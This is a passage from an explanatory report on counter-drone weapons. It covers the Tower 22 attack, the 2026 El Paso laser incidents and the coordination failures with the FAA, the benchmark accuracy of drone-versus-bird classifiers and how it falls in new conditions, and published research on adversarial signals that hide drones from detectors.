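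The crew had received no machine recommendation, so automation bias cannot explain the error. The investigators pointed to other causes. The crew worked 12-hour shifts and was exhausted. An enlisted leader, rather than an officer, was in charge at night, when an attack was most likely, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Training was poor. The landing drone may have distracted everyone at the critical moment, and the attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with the landing. The Army later cut the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and added training.

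Commanders above the base were also partly responsible. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, refused the base an air-defence system that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. Army Central also refused a radar that was better at detecting drones.

Accounts differ on whether the crew had weapons that could shoot down a drone. The early Associated Press story lists Coyote interceptors, small drones that destroy other drones, among the base's defences. According to the later investigation, Tower 22 had only electronic-warfare systems, which disable a drone or disrupt its path. The refused request supports the later account, because a base with working interceptors would have had less need to ask for a system that could shoot drones down.

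### What might have saved the soldiers

No investigator has published a test of the alternatives, so what follows is inference.

The failure was in classifying the track, or in deciding whether to classify it. An automated classifier could plausibly have helped, because software does not tire during a 12-hour shift and can examine a second track while people watch the first. A simple speed rule might have been enough, without machine learning. Most birds in level flight are much slower than 50 metres a second, so such a rule could have flagged the track if the drone was flying that fast. The main reason for doubt is that the radar may have given a weak or intermittent track, which would have left software with little more to work with than the crew had.

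A standing rule to turn the camera to any unknown object approaching the base would have been even simpler. The American drone was landing where the crew expected it, so looking away for a few seconds would have carried little risk.

The alarm would not have needed to be very accurate, because the most useful response was to take cover. A classifier like the one in the quiet-day example, with about 25 alarms a day, 5 of them correct, would be too inaccurate to justify sending 350 people to the bunkers each time, since they would soon stop going. But a crew could easily point a camera at 25 objects a day, and after the 4 a.m. warning the crew had reason to act on weaker evidence than usual.

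Automating the shot would have made less difference. If the investigators were right about the base's equipment, it had no interceptor to launch. It is unknown whether jamming would have stopped this drone. A system with interceptors would also have had to distinguish the attacking drone from the American one landing at the same time.

It would have helped if software had compared a list of friendly flights with the radar picture and warned the crew that an object on the screen matched nothing on the list. The list alone would have added little, because the crew already knew about its own drone. Taking longer to decide would not have helped, because the crew had four minutes and made no decision.

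### The first laser firing near El Paso

In January 2026 the Pentagon lent U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) a high-energy laser to use against drug smuggling, according to FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. The laser, AeroVironment's LOCUST, tracks a drone and holds a concentrated beam on part of it. CBP fired it in February near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso.

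It is still unclear what CBP fired at. Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites an unnamed U.S. official who told NPR that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone that now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports more than one balloon. OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that the firing "did not hit a target". The Jerusalem Post mentions four suspected cartel drones that CBP reportedly brought down.

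Some of these versions may describe the same event, since a beam that burst a balloon would not have hit a drone. The balloon account has the most support, but its sources are anonymous officials, and the Trump administration has treated the incident as classified.

CBP had good reason to expect drones. Officials told Congress they had detected 60,000 drone flights within about 500 metres of the southern border in the second half of 2024, or roughly 330 a day along its whole length. But very few of those flights can have been attacks. According to a Homeland Security intelligence message, one of the records used for NOTUS's *'Mass Confusion'*, the FAA had assessed that drones from Mexico had flown only for surveillance or smuggling. The FAA was not tracking any armed drones.

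An unknown object near the border may therefore be quite likely to be a drone but very unlikely to be about to hurt anyone. At Tower 22, by contrast, the crew had a specific warning of an attack. Holding fire for another minute in Texas would probably have risked letting a smuggler's drone get away.

If the balloon account is correct, classification failed. A balloon has no propellers, so it produces no micro-Doppler signature, and it drifts with the wind. A classifier trained on balloons could use both facts, and so could a person with time to compare the object's path with the wind. A slower decision is therefore the most likely remedy here. A classifier that had never been trained on balloons might have done no better than CBP, because a model that must choose among familiar classes will assign an unfamiliar object to one of them. A shared list of friendly flights would not have included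 a party balloon, and the object could have looked more suspicious because it wasn't listed. These judgements, too, are inferences from incomplete press accounts.

### The drone near Fort Hancock

About two weeks later, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to CBP near Fort Hancock, a small border town about 50 miles from El Paso. DefenseScoop dates the shootdown to 25 February. Congress and the public learned of it the next day.

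In a joint statement, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP described the target as a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. According to a New York Times report cited by FLYING, a preliminary internal review found that CBP had not told the Pentagon it was flying there. The soldiers therefore treated the aircraft as unknown.

The soldiers correctly classified the object as a drone but failed to identify it as friendly, because two agencies working on the same stretch of border had coordinated poorly. Procedural identification gives the wrong answer when a friendly flight is missing from the agreed plan.

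A more accurate classifier would probably not have saved the drone. It would have identified the track as a drone with high confidence, which might have made the soldiers readier to fire. A shared list of friendly flights would have worked only if CBP had entered the flight, and CBP's failure to notify the military was the original mistake. If the drone had automatically broadcast its identity to the laser's crew, they would not have needed a notice from CBP. A slower decision might also have helped if the soldiers had used the time to call CBP. None of the public accounts gives the drone's behaviour or the time available, so the soldiers may have had a stronger reason to fire than the joint statement suggests.

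### Coordination with civil aviation

A laser beam that misses a drone, or passes beyond it, keeps going. Anyone firing a laser near an airport therefore has to know where other aircraft are, and the aviation regulator has to know when and where the laser may fire. In the El Paso case, the lack of agreement on these points did more harm than the shot.

According to Crellin (2026), in *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing*, the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risks to air traffic on 20 February, but officials said the military went ahead without FAA approval. On the evening of 10 February, the FAA announced a 10-day closure of the airspace over El Paso. Controllers in the airport tower read the alert at about 9 p.m., two and a half hours before the closure began, according to Kelly, Hobbs and Mata (2026), in *The Night the Government Closed the Skies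 Over El Paso*. The controllers had no explanation to give pilots, and neither the local FAA manager nor the mayor had one.

The FAA lifted the closure at 7 the next morning. By then medical evacuation flights had diverted to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, and airlines later canceled more than a dozen flights. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the closure to an incursion by cartel drones, but officials speaking anonymously soon said the laser was the reason.

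The length of the planned closure supports the second explanation. An Army official told the local member of Congress, Veronica Escobar, that 10 days remained in a trial of the lasers. The FAA probably closed the airspace because of shots still to come. If so, perfect classification would not have kept the airport open, because the FAA would have had the same concern about the next firing even if CBP had shot down a real cartel drone.

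The agencies disagreed about what the law required. At a Senate hearing on 26 February, Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, said that the military had to "coordinate" with the FAA but did not need its approval. Senator Jack Reed replied, "The coordination failed" (DroneXL, 2026). According to a letter from Senator Duckworth's office (2026), the law Ditlevson relied on also requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace before anyone uses the weapon. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data for that assessment. Ditlevson also claimed that there had been 14 months of coordination, which could be true even if the Pentagon had not supplied the data.

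Duffy said that closing the airspace had not been a mistake, and did not think that poor communication had caused the problem. But Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told senators in a closed briefing that the El Paso operation "was not well coordinated", which is hard to reconcile with Duffy's account. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the committee that oversees aviation, came to the same view as Bedford after the briefing, according to DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas after briefing* (2026).

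Coordination is likely to get harder. In late 2025 Congress allowed more law-enforcement agencies, including some state and local ones, to take down drones if they have the training. Funk (2026), in *Congress let more law enforcement agencies to down rogue drones*, suggests that this could make episodes like the one in El Paso more likely. If each agency has to notify every other one separately, three agencies need three links and ten need 45. With a shared record of flights and planned firings, each agency would need only one link.

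### The safety test and the laser's return

On 7 and 8 March, officials from several agencies, including the FAA, tested the Army's version of the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767, at the laser's maximum effective range, and defence officials said that it did no damage. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check an automatic shut-off, which prevents the operator from firing when the system detects signals from an aircraft. In April the FAA and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement, which they did not release, and said that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft.

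Unlike the software in Patriot's automatic mode, the shut-off software can block a shot but cannot start one, so a fault in it may cause a missed attacker but cannot by itself cause a false engagement. During the test, for example, the laser shut down unexpectedly, and the testers eventually found that it had detected an unrelated aircraft approaching an airport in Albuquerque, miles from the range. El Paso's airport handles more than 100 commercial flights on a typical weekday, so similar interruptions could be frequent there.

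The published results concern the danger to crewed aircraft and are reassuring about it, although the agencies have not said how many trials they ran. The results give much less reason to think that the February mistakes could not recur. A balloon sends no signal to trigger the shut-off. The CBP drone might have triggered the shut-off if it was transmitting a signal that the system recognises, but there is no public information on whether it was. An aircraft that sends no signal would be as unprotected as the Tornado was in 2003.

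The Army put the laser back into use on the border in late August. *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the laser destroyed 11 drones in 10 days in the Rio Grande Valley. Officials acknowledged that smugglers changing their routes could explain part of the reported 75% drop. In *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, the Army's account of the first engagements, C. Todd Lopez (2026) writes that the task force identified a drone as hostile because it was directly supporting activities that physically threatened American personnel. This is a stricter test than treating any unknown drone in military airspace as a threat, and it might have spared the CBP drone.

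Eleven engagements are too few to show that the problem is solved. Even if all 11 drones were hostile, which nobody outside the military has confirmed, a tester could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 24% of such engagements are mistaken. The military had also been stopping drones by jamming, which sends some of them back toward their operators. Officials count about 300 suspected cartel drones stopped since the start of the year. A commander told CBS News that the laser has the advantage of preventing smugglers from reusing a drone. But it would probably also destroy a friendly drone targeted by mistake, which might have survived jamming.

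No official body appears to have published a finding on either February firing. On 13 March Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both incidents jointly. In April the Pentagon's inspector general announced a broader review of whether the armed services were following Task Force 401's guidance. In June the office changed the review's subject to how well the military's counter-drone systems work together, according to DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026). The announcement does not mention Texas. A House committee voted in June to require the Pentagon to report on its coordination with the FAA and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Gabrielle Lopez's *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (2026). Until one of these inquiries publishes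 the sensor data and how much time each crew had, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who fired misread good evidence or had too little of it.

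## Telling drones from birds, and what happens in new conditions

Birds can resemble small drones both on radar and on camera, and telling the two apart is a standard test of classifier accuracy. Researchers score this test in two ways. A per-frame score counts each image separately, while a per-track score counts one answer for each object, usually after combining many frames. The per-track score matters more for a decision to fire, because that decision concerns an object, but most image benchmarks report per-frame scores.

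### Shape and motion on camera

A camera classifier usually starts with a small patch of the image around an object that other software has found. Luesutthiviboon, de Croon and colleagues measured how much the object's shape and motion each contribute to telling drones from birds in *Improving visual differentiation of drones and birds in aerial surveillance* (2026). Their shape network resizes the patch to 28 × 28 pixels and passes it through two layers of filters. Each filter is a small grid of numbers that slides across the patch and gives a high value where the brightness matches its pattern, such as an edge. The second layer combines the results of the first, and a final step turns its output into one score for "drone" and one for "bird". Training adjusts the numbers in the filters until the scores match the labels.

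The motion network receives the object's median speed, acceleration and rate of turn, its apparent size, the length of the track so far, and the track's tortuosity, which is the distance travelled divided by the straight-line distance from start to finish. A straight path has a tortuosity of 1. A bird that covers 60 pixels along a curve and ends up 20 pixels from where it started has a tortuosity of 3.

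The researchers filmed drones and birds with an infrared camera at two former air bases in the Netherlands. The drones were up to about 1,000 metres away. The researchers used 100 clips of drones and 100 of birds, with an average length of about 4 seconds. Classification was correct in 76% of frames using shape alone and 81% using shape and motion together. To classify a whole track, the researchers combined its frame results in a weighted vote, giving more weight to classifications made with higher confidence. This correctly classified 159 of the 200 tracks (80%) using shape alone, 141 (70%) using motion alone, and 168 (84%) using both.

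Taking a majority vote across the frames of each clip raised accuracy only from 76% to 80%. Clips averaged about 45 frames, so if errors in different frames were independent, the vote would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The small gain means that the errors were concentrated in particular clips. A drone that looks like a bird in one frame tends to look like one in the next.

Motion helped most with small objects that the camera had followed for some time, where it added as much as 22 percentage points per frame. But how a drone moves depends on how it is flown. In the Dutch recordings, the birds turned and accelerated more than the drones, many of which flew straight lines, probably on autopilot. The team also tested its method on older recordings by Svanström and colleagues, in which pilots flew quadcopters by hand, and there the reverse was true. The researchers retrained their networks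 for the second set, so they did not measure performance without retraining. A motion rule learned at the Dutch bases would probably have treated the movement of many hand-flown drones as evidence that they were birds.

### Rotor blades and wingbeats on radar

A bird's wings and a drone's rotor blades both produce micro-Doppler signatures, but the wings' frequency shifts are much smaller. A part moving toward the radar at speed v shifts the echo's frequency by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. If a drone's 12-centimetre blades turn 100 times a second, their tips move at about 75 metres a second, which gives a shift of up to about 5,000 hertz at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. If a bird beats its wings four times a second and the tips swing 30 centimetres above and below the body, their peak speed is about 7.5 metres a second and the shift at the same wavelength is at most about 500 hertz.

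A two-bladed rotor's pattern also repeats faster, 200 times a second compared with four for this bird. A radar therefore has to observe the bird for a quarter of a second to record one full wingbeat, but a rotating antenna may point in each direction for only a few hundredths of a second. A gliding bird produces no wingbeat.

The software may therefore have to treat the lack of a rotor pattern as evidence of a bird. It can then mislabel a distant drone as a bird because the rotor pattern is too faint to detect, and so probably miss an attacker.

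Radar tests with wild birds are hard to control because nobody can choose where the birds fly. *Classification of Drones Using Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2024) instead used a mechanical bird and two quadcopter models, and compared four kinds of classifier after adding artificial noise and reflections to the radar data. This design allows a fair comparison of the classifiers but is weaker evidence about real birds, since a machine probably beats its wings more regularly than a gull does.

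### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known camera benchmark is the Drone-vs-Bird challenge, which a group of research institutes has run since the late 2010s. Entrants must raise an alarm and give a position when a drone appears in a video, but not when a bird does, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *WOSDETC Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge*. For the 2025 edition at IJCNN, a conference on neural networks, the organisers asked for methods that cope with weak contrast, long range, poor visibility and cluttered backgrounds. The challenge dataset has about 97,400 images from 77 videos, according to *LRDDv3* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset.

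One entry, *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025), searched both each whole image and enlarged segments of it, in which a small drone covered more pixels. Its average precision was 0.74 over seven validation videos. The method did worse on a video of a drone crossing a hillside, because distant rocks and bushes resembled small drones. Searching the segments found the drone more often there, but it added so many false detections that searching only the whole image scored better.

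Despite its name, the challenge provides limited evidence about birds. Luesutthiviboon and colleagues note that drones dominate the videos and that nobody has labelled the birds, so a tester can count false alarms but can't calculate the share of birds that a model correctly ignored. The BirDrone dataset, which *LRDDv3* also lists, has 2,617 images of drones and only 353 of birds, so a program that always answered "drone" would be right 88% of the time.

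In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center tested seven versions of YOLO, a family of models that find and classify objects in a single pass over an image. They trained all seven on thermal videos from the CST Anti-UAV collection and tested them on other videos from the same collection. Nearly nine in ten of the drones covered less than 16 × 16 pixels. The model they studied most closely missed 54% of drones, and 3% of its alarms were false. Another version missed 42%, but 37% of its alarms were false.

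| Test | Data | Target size or distance | Result per frame | Result per track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-vs-Bird, one 2025 entry | Visible light; 97,400 images, 77 videos | Varies | Average precision 0.74 on seven videos | Not scored |
| CST Anti-UAV | Infrared; 238,000 frames, 220 videos | Mostly under 16 × 16 pixels | 54% of drones missed; 3% of alarms false | Not scored |
| Dutch air bases | Infrared; 9,018 frames, 200 clips | Up to about 1,000 metres | 81% correct | 84% correct |
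| Svanström recordings, selected clips | Infrared; 12,036 frames, 102 clips | Under 15 pixels; up to about 200 metres | 97% correct | 98% correct |

The tests in the last two rows are easier in that their classifiers received a box already drawn around the object and only had to choose between two labels, while the models in the first two rows also had to find the drone. Even so, the same method scored 84% on one set of tracks and 98% on the other, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either figure.

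### A new camera or background

A detector's average accuracy can hide conditions in which it misses most drones. In the CST test, the model missed 12% of drones in videos filmed over water and 22% against the sky, but 68% in urban scenes, even though buildings appeared in 43% of the training frames. It also missed 34% of drones between 16 and 32 pixels across and 71% of those under 8 pixels, so drones are harder to detect when they are far away and an early warning would be most useful.

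Temperature had a similar effect. The miss rate was 38% for drones that stood out from their surroundings and 65% for those at nearly the same temperature. A small drone may also be in front of a warm building, so the figures do not isolate the effect of each condition.

Lenhard and colleagues then tested detectors on image collections not used to train them. The model trained on CST missed 54% of drones in that collection but 99.9% in LRDDv3's thermal images, where 98% of its few alarms were false. The LRDDv3 images were taken from another drone and show temperature in false colour, while the CST images are in shades of grey. The researchers could not separate the effect of the colours from that of the viewpoint. A person would probably adapt to the new colours within minutes.

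A more controlled comparison used two thermal cameras that had filmed the same flights in Hamburg. On footage from the sharper camera, a detector trained with that camera had an average precision of 0.69, but one trained with the other camera reached only 0.46. On the other camera's footage, the detector trained with the sharper camera did almost as well as the one trained with that footage's own camera (0.61 against 0.63). The cameras stood in slightly different places, which may also have affected the results. Still, the comparison suggests that replacing a camera can invalidate a detector's test results, even if the site and the drones stay the same.

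Many thermal cameras adjust their contrast automatically as the scene changes. In one Hamburg sequence, the detector lost a drone after an abrupt change in contrast, although the drone was still visible in the following frames. Letters and symbols that cameras print on the image also caused errors, including false detections of the characters themselves.

Weather has received less attention, and *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions on Vision-Based UAV Detection* calls it an overlooked issue for camera systems. Simulated image faults give a rough idea of how much it could affect detection. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, added noise, blur and uneven lighting to paired visible and infrared images from the Svanström recordings. They reduced each image patch to a few numbers and, instead of training a detector, calculated an upper limit on how often a simple statistical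 model would confuse birds with drones. Severe speckle noise raised this limit from 15% to 38% for visible images, but only from 16% to 22% for infrared. With severe blur, the two kinds of image did about equally badly, so neither sensor is more robust in all conditions.

### Radio detectors at new sites

Radio detectors have some of the highest published scores, but also some of the largest drops in new conditions. In *Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based RF UAV Detectors*, Elyousseph and Altamimi (2024) argued that earlier studies had taken their training and test data from the same recordings, so an accuracy of 99% was little guide to how a detector would perform in a new location. They recorded a drone's radio controller at one indoor and two outdoor sites, trained two models on the indoor signals only, and tested both models at all three sites.

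One model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, received a list of 4,096 signal-strength values. The other, an image classifier, received a graph of the same values. On the ordinary indoor test, XGBoost looked slightly better, missing none of 400 controller recordings while the image classifier missed three.

The ranking of the two models reversed outdoors. With the weakest signals, the image classifier detected the controller in 99 of 100 recordings indoors, 81 at the first outdoor site and 53 at the second. XGBoost detected it in 100 indoors, but only 44 at the first outdoor site and 1 at the second. The signals were about equally strong at all three sites, so distance does not explain the difference. Reflections and other radio traffic, which vary by location, are more likely causes. The experiment used one type of controller and three sites, which is too few to conclude that image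 classifiers are generally more robust, but it does show that results from one site may not predict which model will do better at another.

*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) tested whether the leakage found earlier in drone sound files also affects DroneRF, a widely used set of radio recordings. The task was to distinguish two drone models, each with only four independent recordings. The F1 score was 0.74 with a random split but fell to 0.46, about the level of guessing, when whole recordings were held out for the test.

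Shulman also explains why a small number of recordings makes this likely. Each recording has its own background noise and reflections, which all its segments share. If a model uses more features than there are recordings, it can nearly always find a rule that matches each recording to its label, even one unrelated to drones. In a simulation with 20 features and 16 recordings, a classifier scored 100% on a random split and 50% on new recordings, where the best possible method could have reached 65%.

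In the same study, the score for detecting whether any drone was present hardly changed in the stricter test. This is weak evidence that detection works in new conditions, because DroneRF has only one recording without a drone, and segments of it still appeared in both the training and the test data. The controller experiment shows that detection can also fail at a new site.

*Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a live test of a radio detector, in which the drone and video transmitter differed from those used to create the training data. The researchers treat the result as preliminary evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of one transmitter, but they caution against applying it to all drones of this kind.

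### Why confidence can stay high

A drop in accuracy would be less dangerous if the classifier's confidence dropped with it, because the system could then pass doubtful tracks to a person. Often it does not. Most classifiers calculate a raw score for each class and turn the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. With two classes and raw scores a and b, the confidence in "drone" is

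e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The confidence depends only on the difference between the scores. A clear image of a drone might score 6 for "drone" and 1 for "bird", giving 99.3% confidence that it is a drone. A balloon, which matches both classes poorly, might score −2 and −7 and get the same 99.3%. The percentages have to add up to 100, so if the only classes are "drone" and "bird", the formula can't give both a low percentage, even when the object is neither.

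Training makes this worse. The usual error measure keeps falling as confidence in the right answer approaches 100%, so training continues to push the raw scores apart even after the model classifies every training example correctly. This process doesn't teach the model to give moderate scores to objects missing from the training data.

*Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021) found that radar classifiers for self-driving cars had very high average accuracy but untrustworthy confidence scores. Drone classifiers do a different task but commonly use the same softmax step to produce these scores.

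A model's confidence can also fall too far in new conditions. When Lenhard and colleagues ran the CST model on footage from the sharper Hamburg camera, about 90% of its alarms were correct, but it missed 93% of the drones. They used the same alarm threshold, a confidence of 0.25, in every test. A lower threshold might have caught some of the missed drones, but an operator at a new site would need labelled data from that site to know which threshold to choose.

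### How much the remedies help

The most obvious remedy is more varied training data, and footage from the Hamburg cameras gives a rough measure of how much it helps. Adding the sharper camera's footage to a detector trained only on the other camera's raised average precision on the sharper camera's images from 0.46 to 0.62. On the unrelated CST videos, the same addition raised average precision only from 0.28 to 0.29.

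The controller experiment followed the same pattern. XGBoost detected none of the weakest indoor signals until it had trained on examples of them. It then detected all 100 indoors but still failed almost completely at one of the outdoor sites. Collecting recordings at every possible site would be impractical, especially for a portable detector.

Variety in the training data can matter more than quantity or a close match to the test conditions. The Hamburg test images came from a university campus. A detector trained on footage from the same cameras at Hamburg's harbour missed 76% of the drones in the campus images, while one trained on the more diverse CST videos missed 64%. LRDDv3 has the smallest training set of the three collections, but detectors trained on it did better on the CST videos than those trained on Hamburg footage.

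Synthetic images are a cheaper source of variety. *SimD3* (2026) presents a computer-generated collection of images, including drones carrying loads and birds as distractors. A detector trained on these and real images found 73% of drones in test images from the same real collection, and 90% of its alarms were correct. On two unfamiliar real collections, it found only 37% of drones, and 42% and 55% of its alarms were correct, respectively. The detector's modified network design helped somewhat, since the unmodified version found only 25% of drones in the second collection. Both versions had trained on synthetic images, so the comparison does not show how much those images contributed, but they did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar collections.

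Calibration adjusts confidence scores to match how often the model is right, so that about 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are correct. A common method divides all the raw scores by a constant chosen using separate labelled data. With a constant of 2.5, the 99.3% in the example above becomes 88%. But the drone's score and the balloon's score change by the same amount, so the adjustment doesn't separate them. It also doesn't correct wrong labels, because the highest-scoring class stays the highest.

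The base-rate problem also affects calibrated scores. If a classifier calibrated on equal numbers of drones and birds labels a track "drone" with 90% confidence, but only 5 in 1,000 tracks at the base are drones, the chance that the track is a drone is about 4%. Software can correct for this only if someone knows the local base rate.

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs deals with the balloon more directly. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines open-set recognition as labelling objects from known classes correctly and assigning everything else to an extra class, "unknown". One approach measures how far an input lies from the training examples of each class and rejects it if the distance is too great. In *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) combined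 two descriptions of a drone's radio signal: a synchronisation pattern used by one large manufacturer and an image of how the signal's frequencies change over time. They report improvements over existing methods of at least 7.5% in recognising unfamiliar signals and 1.7% in classifying drones. The tests used existing recordings with artificial noise added, so the gain at a new site could be smaller.

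*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) also groups rejected signals and trains the classifier to recognize the new drone types it finds. This would help a system keep up with new drones, but a network that learns new classes can forget old ones, so each update would need its own test.

When a classifier rejects an object as unknown, the standing order determines what happens next. Under "weapons free", a balloon can be fired on even if the classifier correctly labels it "unknown".

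Fusion has produced modest gains. Adding motion to shape corrected a net nine tracks out of 200 in the Dutch recordings and one out of 102 in the Svanström recordings. Raghavan and colleagues calculated a larger benefit from combining visible and infrared images. For targets of 12 to 16 pixels, their limit on the error rate was 15% for visible images, 20% for infrared and 5% for both together, but the combined version used twice as many numbers to describe each target. When they kept the total the same, the combined limit was 14%, barely better than visible images alone. The two images also have to line up, and in about one in six of the pairs they measured, the offset between the cameras was larger than the target.

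### From a lower score to missed drones and wrong shots

The table applies the reported SimD3 figures to an invented attack to show what such a drop could mean for a weapon. In this attack, 100 hostile drones approach, and the system makes one decision about each and fires at everything that raises an alarm.

| Per 100 hostile drones | Familiar collection | VisioDECT (unfamiliar) | LRDD (unfamiliar) |
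|---|---|---|---|
| Drones detected | 73 | 37 | 37 |
| Missed attackers | 27 | 63 | 63 |
| False engagements | 8 | 50 | 29 |

In the VisioDECT column, the system fires at more non-drones than drones. The number of false engagements is based on the proportion of drones in the test images, so it would be different when drones are less common.

Real systems rarely fire on a single frame, so suppose the software requires a detection in at least three of five frames. If the frames were independent, the system would catch 88 of the 100 drones under familiar conditions, up from 73 with a single frame. On VisioDECT it would catch only 26, down from 37. A majority rule helps only if the detector finds the drone in most frames, and otherwise it makes the system miss more drones. An engineer who tuned the rule on familiar data would see a clear benefit and might not expect it to reduce detections in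 new conditions.

Frames are not independent, as the Dutch clips showed, so the rule's true effect is probably smaller. A reasonable range is 12 to 27 missed attackers under familiar conditions and 63 to 74 under unfamiliar ones. Like tracking, the rule would remove brief false alarms but not persistent ones.

Human approval would correct only some of these errors. On the VisioDECT figures, an operator who approved each shot would have to reject 50 of 87 alarms, and could prevent many false engagements if there was time to examine each object. But the 63 missed drones would raise no alarm, so the operator would have nothing to review. The crew might not notice that the detector had become worse. They could identify extra false alarms by checking them, but the software would have no record of a missed drone, so they would learn of it only if another sensor detected it or it reached its target.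 To measure the miss rate at a new site, the crew would have to fly its own drones there and count how many the system missed.

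## Adversarial examples against radio and camera detectors

The detectors in the previous section lost accuracy although nobody was trying to fool them. An attacker who designs an adversarial example deliberately looks for such errors and can aim for a particular one, such as making a detector miss one drone while it otherwise works normally. Researchers have often done this with stored images and recordings. They have run fewer physical tests, and hardly any of those involved drones.

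### Why a chosen change works better than noise

To a computer, an image or a stretch of radio signal is a long list of numbers, x. The attacker adds a second list, d, so that the detector receives

x' = x + d

A limit on the power of d (the average of its squared values) keeps the change small. Without the limit the problem would be trivial, because anyone can hide a signal under a much stronger one.

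The simplest model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score for "drone". Suppose it has four inputs with weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and each input may change by 0.1 in either direction. Random changes partly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.2. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each change so that together the four lower the score by 0.4.

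For a classifier with n inputs, the best-chosen change moves the score √n times as far as random noise of the same power typically does. That is twice as far with four inputs and 1,000 times as far with a million, roughly the number of pixels in a small photograph. With a million inputs, random noise would need a million times the power to typically move the score as far.

A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum but often behaves roughly like one when its input changes slightly. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) credits this explanation of adversarial examples to Goodfellow and colleagues. Training on noisy data does not remove the weakness, because random noise almost never lines up with the weights. In practice an attacker gets much less than the full advantage, because the change must survive printing or transmission and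 work without the attacker knowing exactly what the sensor will receive.

### Hiding one drone from radio detectors

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel describe what they believe is the first physical adversarial attack on radio detectors that work with images. Such a detector converts the radio signal into a spectrogram, a picture of signal strength with time on one axis and frequency on the other, and searches it with the same kind of model that finds objects in photographs. The researchers transmitted an interfering signal alongside a drone's own, aiming to make the detector miss one model of drone and still report the others.

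The team recorded four drone models and trained five detectors, four of them versions of YOLO. The fifth, Faster R-CNN, proposes regions of the picture that may contain an object, then classifies each one. In the first tests, software added the interfering signal to the recordings at about a tenth of the drone's average power. The table shows the lowest and highest average precision among the five detectors when the attacker tried to hide a Mavic 2 Zoom, a small camera drone.

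| What the attacker had | Score for the hidden drone | Score for the other drones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90–0.98 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Random noise of equal power | 0.90–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| The detector itself | 0–0.08 | 0.81–0.96 |
| Stand-ins for all five detector types | 0.23–0.54 | 0.92–0.97 |
| A stand-in of the same type only | 0.35–0.62 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Stand-ins for the other four types only | 0.33–0.64 | 0.94–0.98 |

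Random noise had almost no effect, so the power of the interference cannot explain the result. The comparison slightly overstates the attack's advantage over noise, because the researchers had included noisy signals in the detectors' training.

An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was designed on. In the last row of the table, attacks transferred only partially to an unseen type of detector. They cut scores by roughly a third to two thirds, whereas an attacker with access to the detector itself cut scores almost to zero. Knowing the detector's type helped surprisingly little, since an attacker with a single stand-in of the right type did about as well as one who had every type except the right one.

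Even the attacker in the last row had stand-in models trained on recordings of the same drones, made with the same receiver and converted to spectrograms in the same way. Elyousseph and Altamimi's radio experiment showed that a new site alone can change a detector's behaviour. Attacks might therefore transfer less well than these figures suggest when the attacker is unfamiliar with a fielded detector's equipment.

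The attack was also less consistent against the other three drones. In 4 of the 15 combinations of drone and detector, the score stayed at 0.8 or higher, even though the attacker had stand-ins for all five types of detector. Gazit and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as typically similar. When the attacker tried to hide the Mavic Pro, two detectors still scored 0.90 and 0.92, while a third fell to 0.23. An attacker who could not test the signal on the real detector would not know which of these results to expect.

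### The test over the air

For the physical test, the researchers placed the drones 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiving antenna and tried to hide the Mavic 2 Zoom again, using stand-ins for all five detector types. The detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the drone's transmissions without the interfering signal, and between 71.5% and 100% with it. With the signal on, they missed at least 99% in 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance.

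The detectors still detected most signals from the other drones, missing up to 18.3% during the attack and up to 14.7% without it. Faster R-CNN missed fewer of them during the attack at all three distances, which suggests that the rates varied by several percentage points between recordings.

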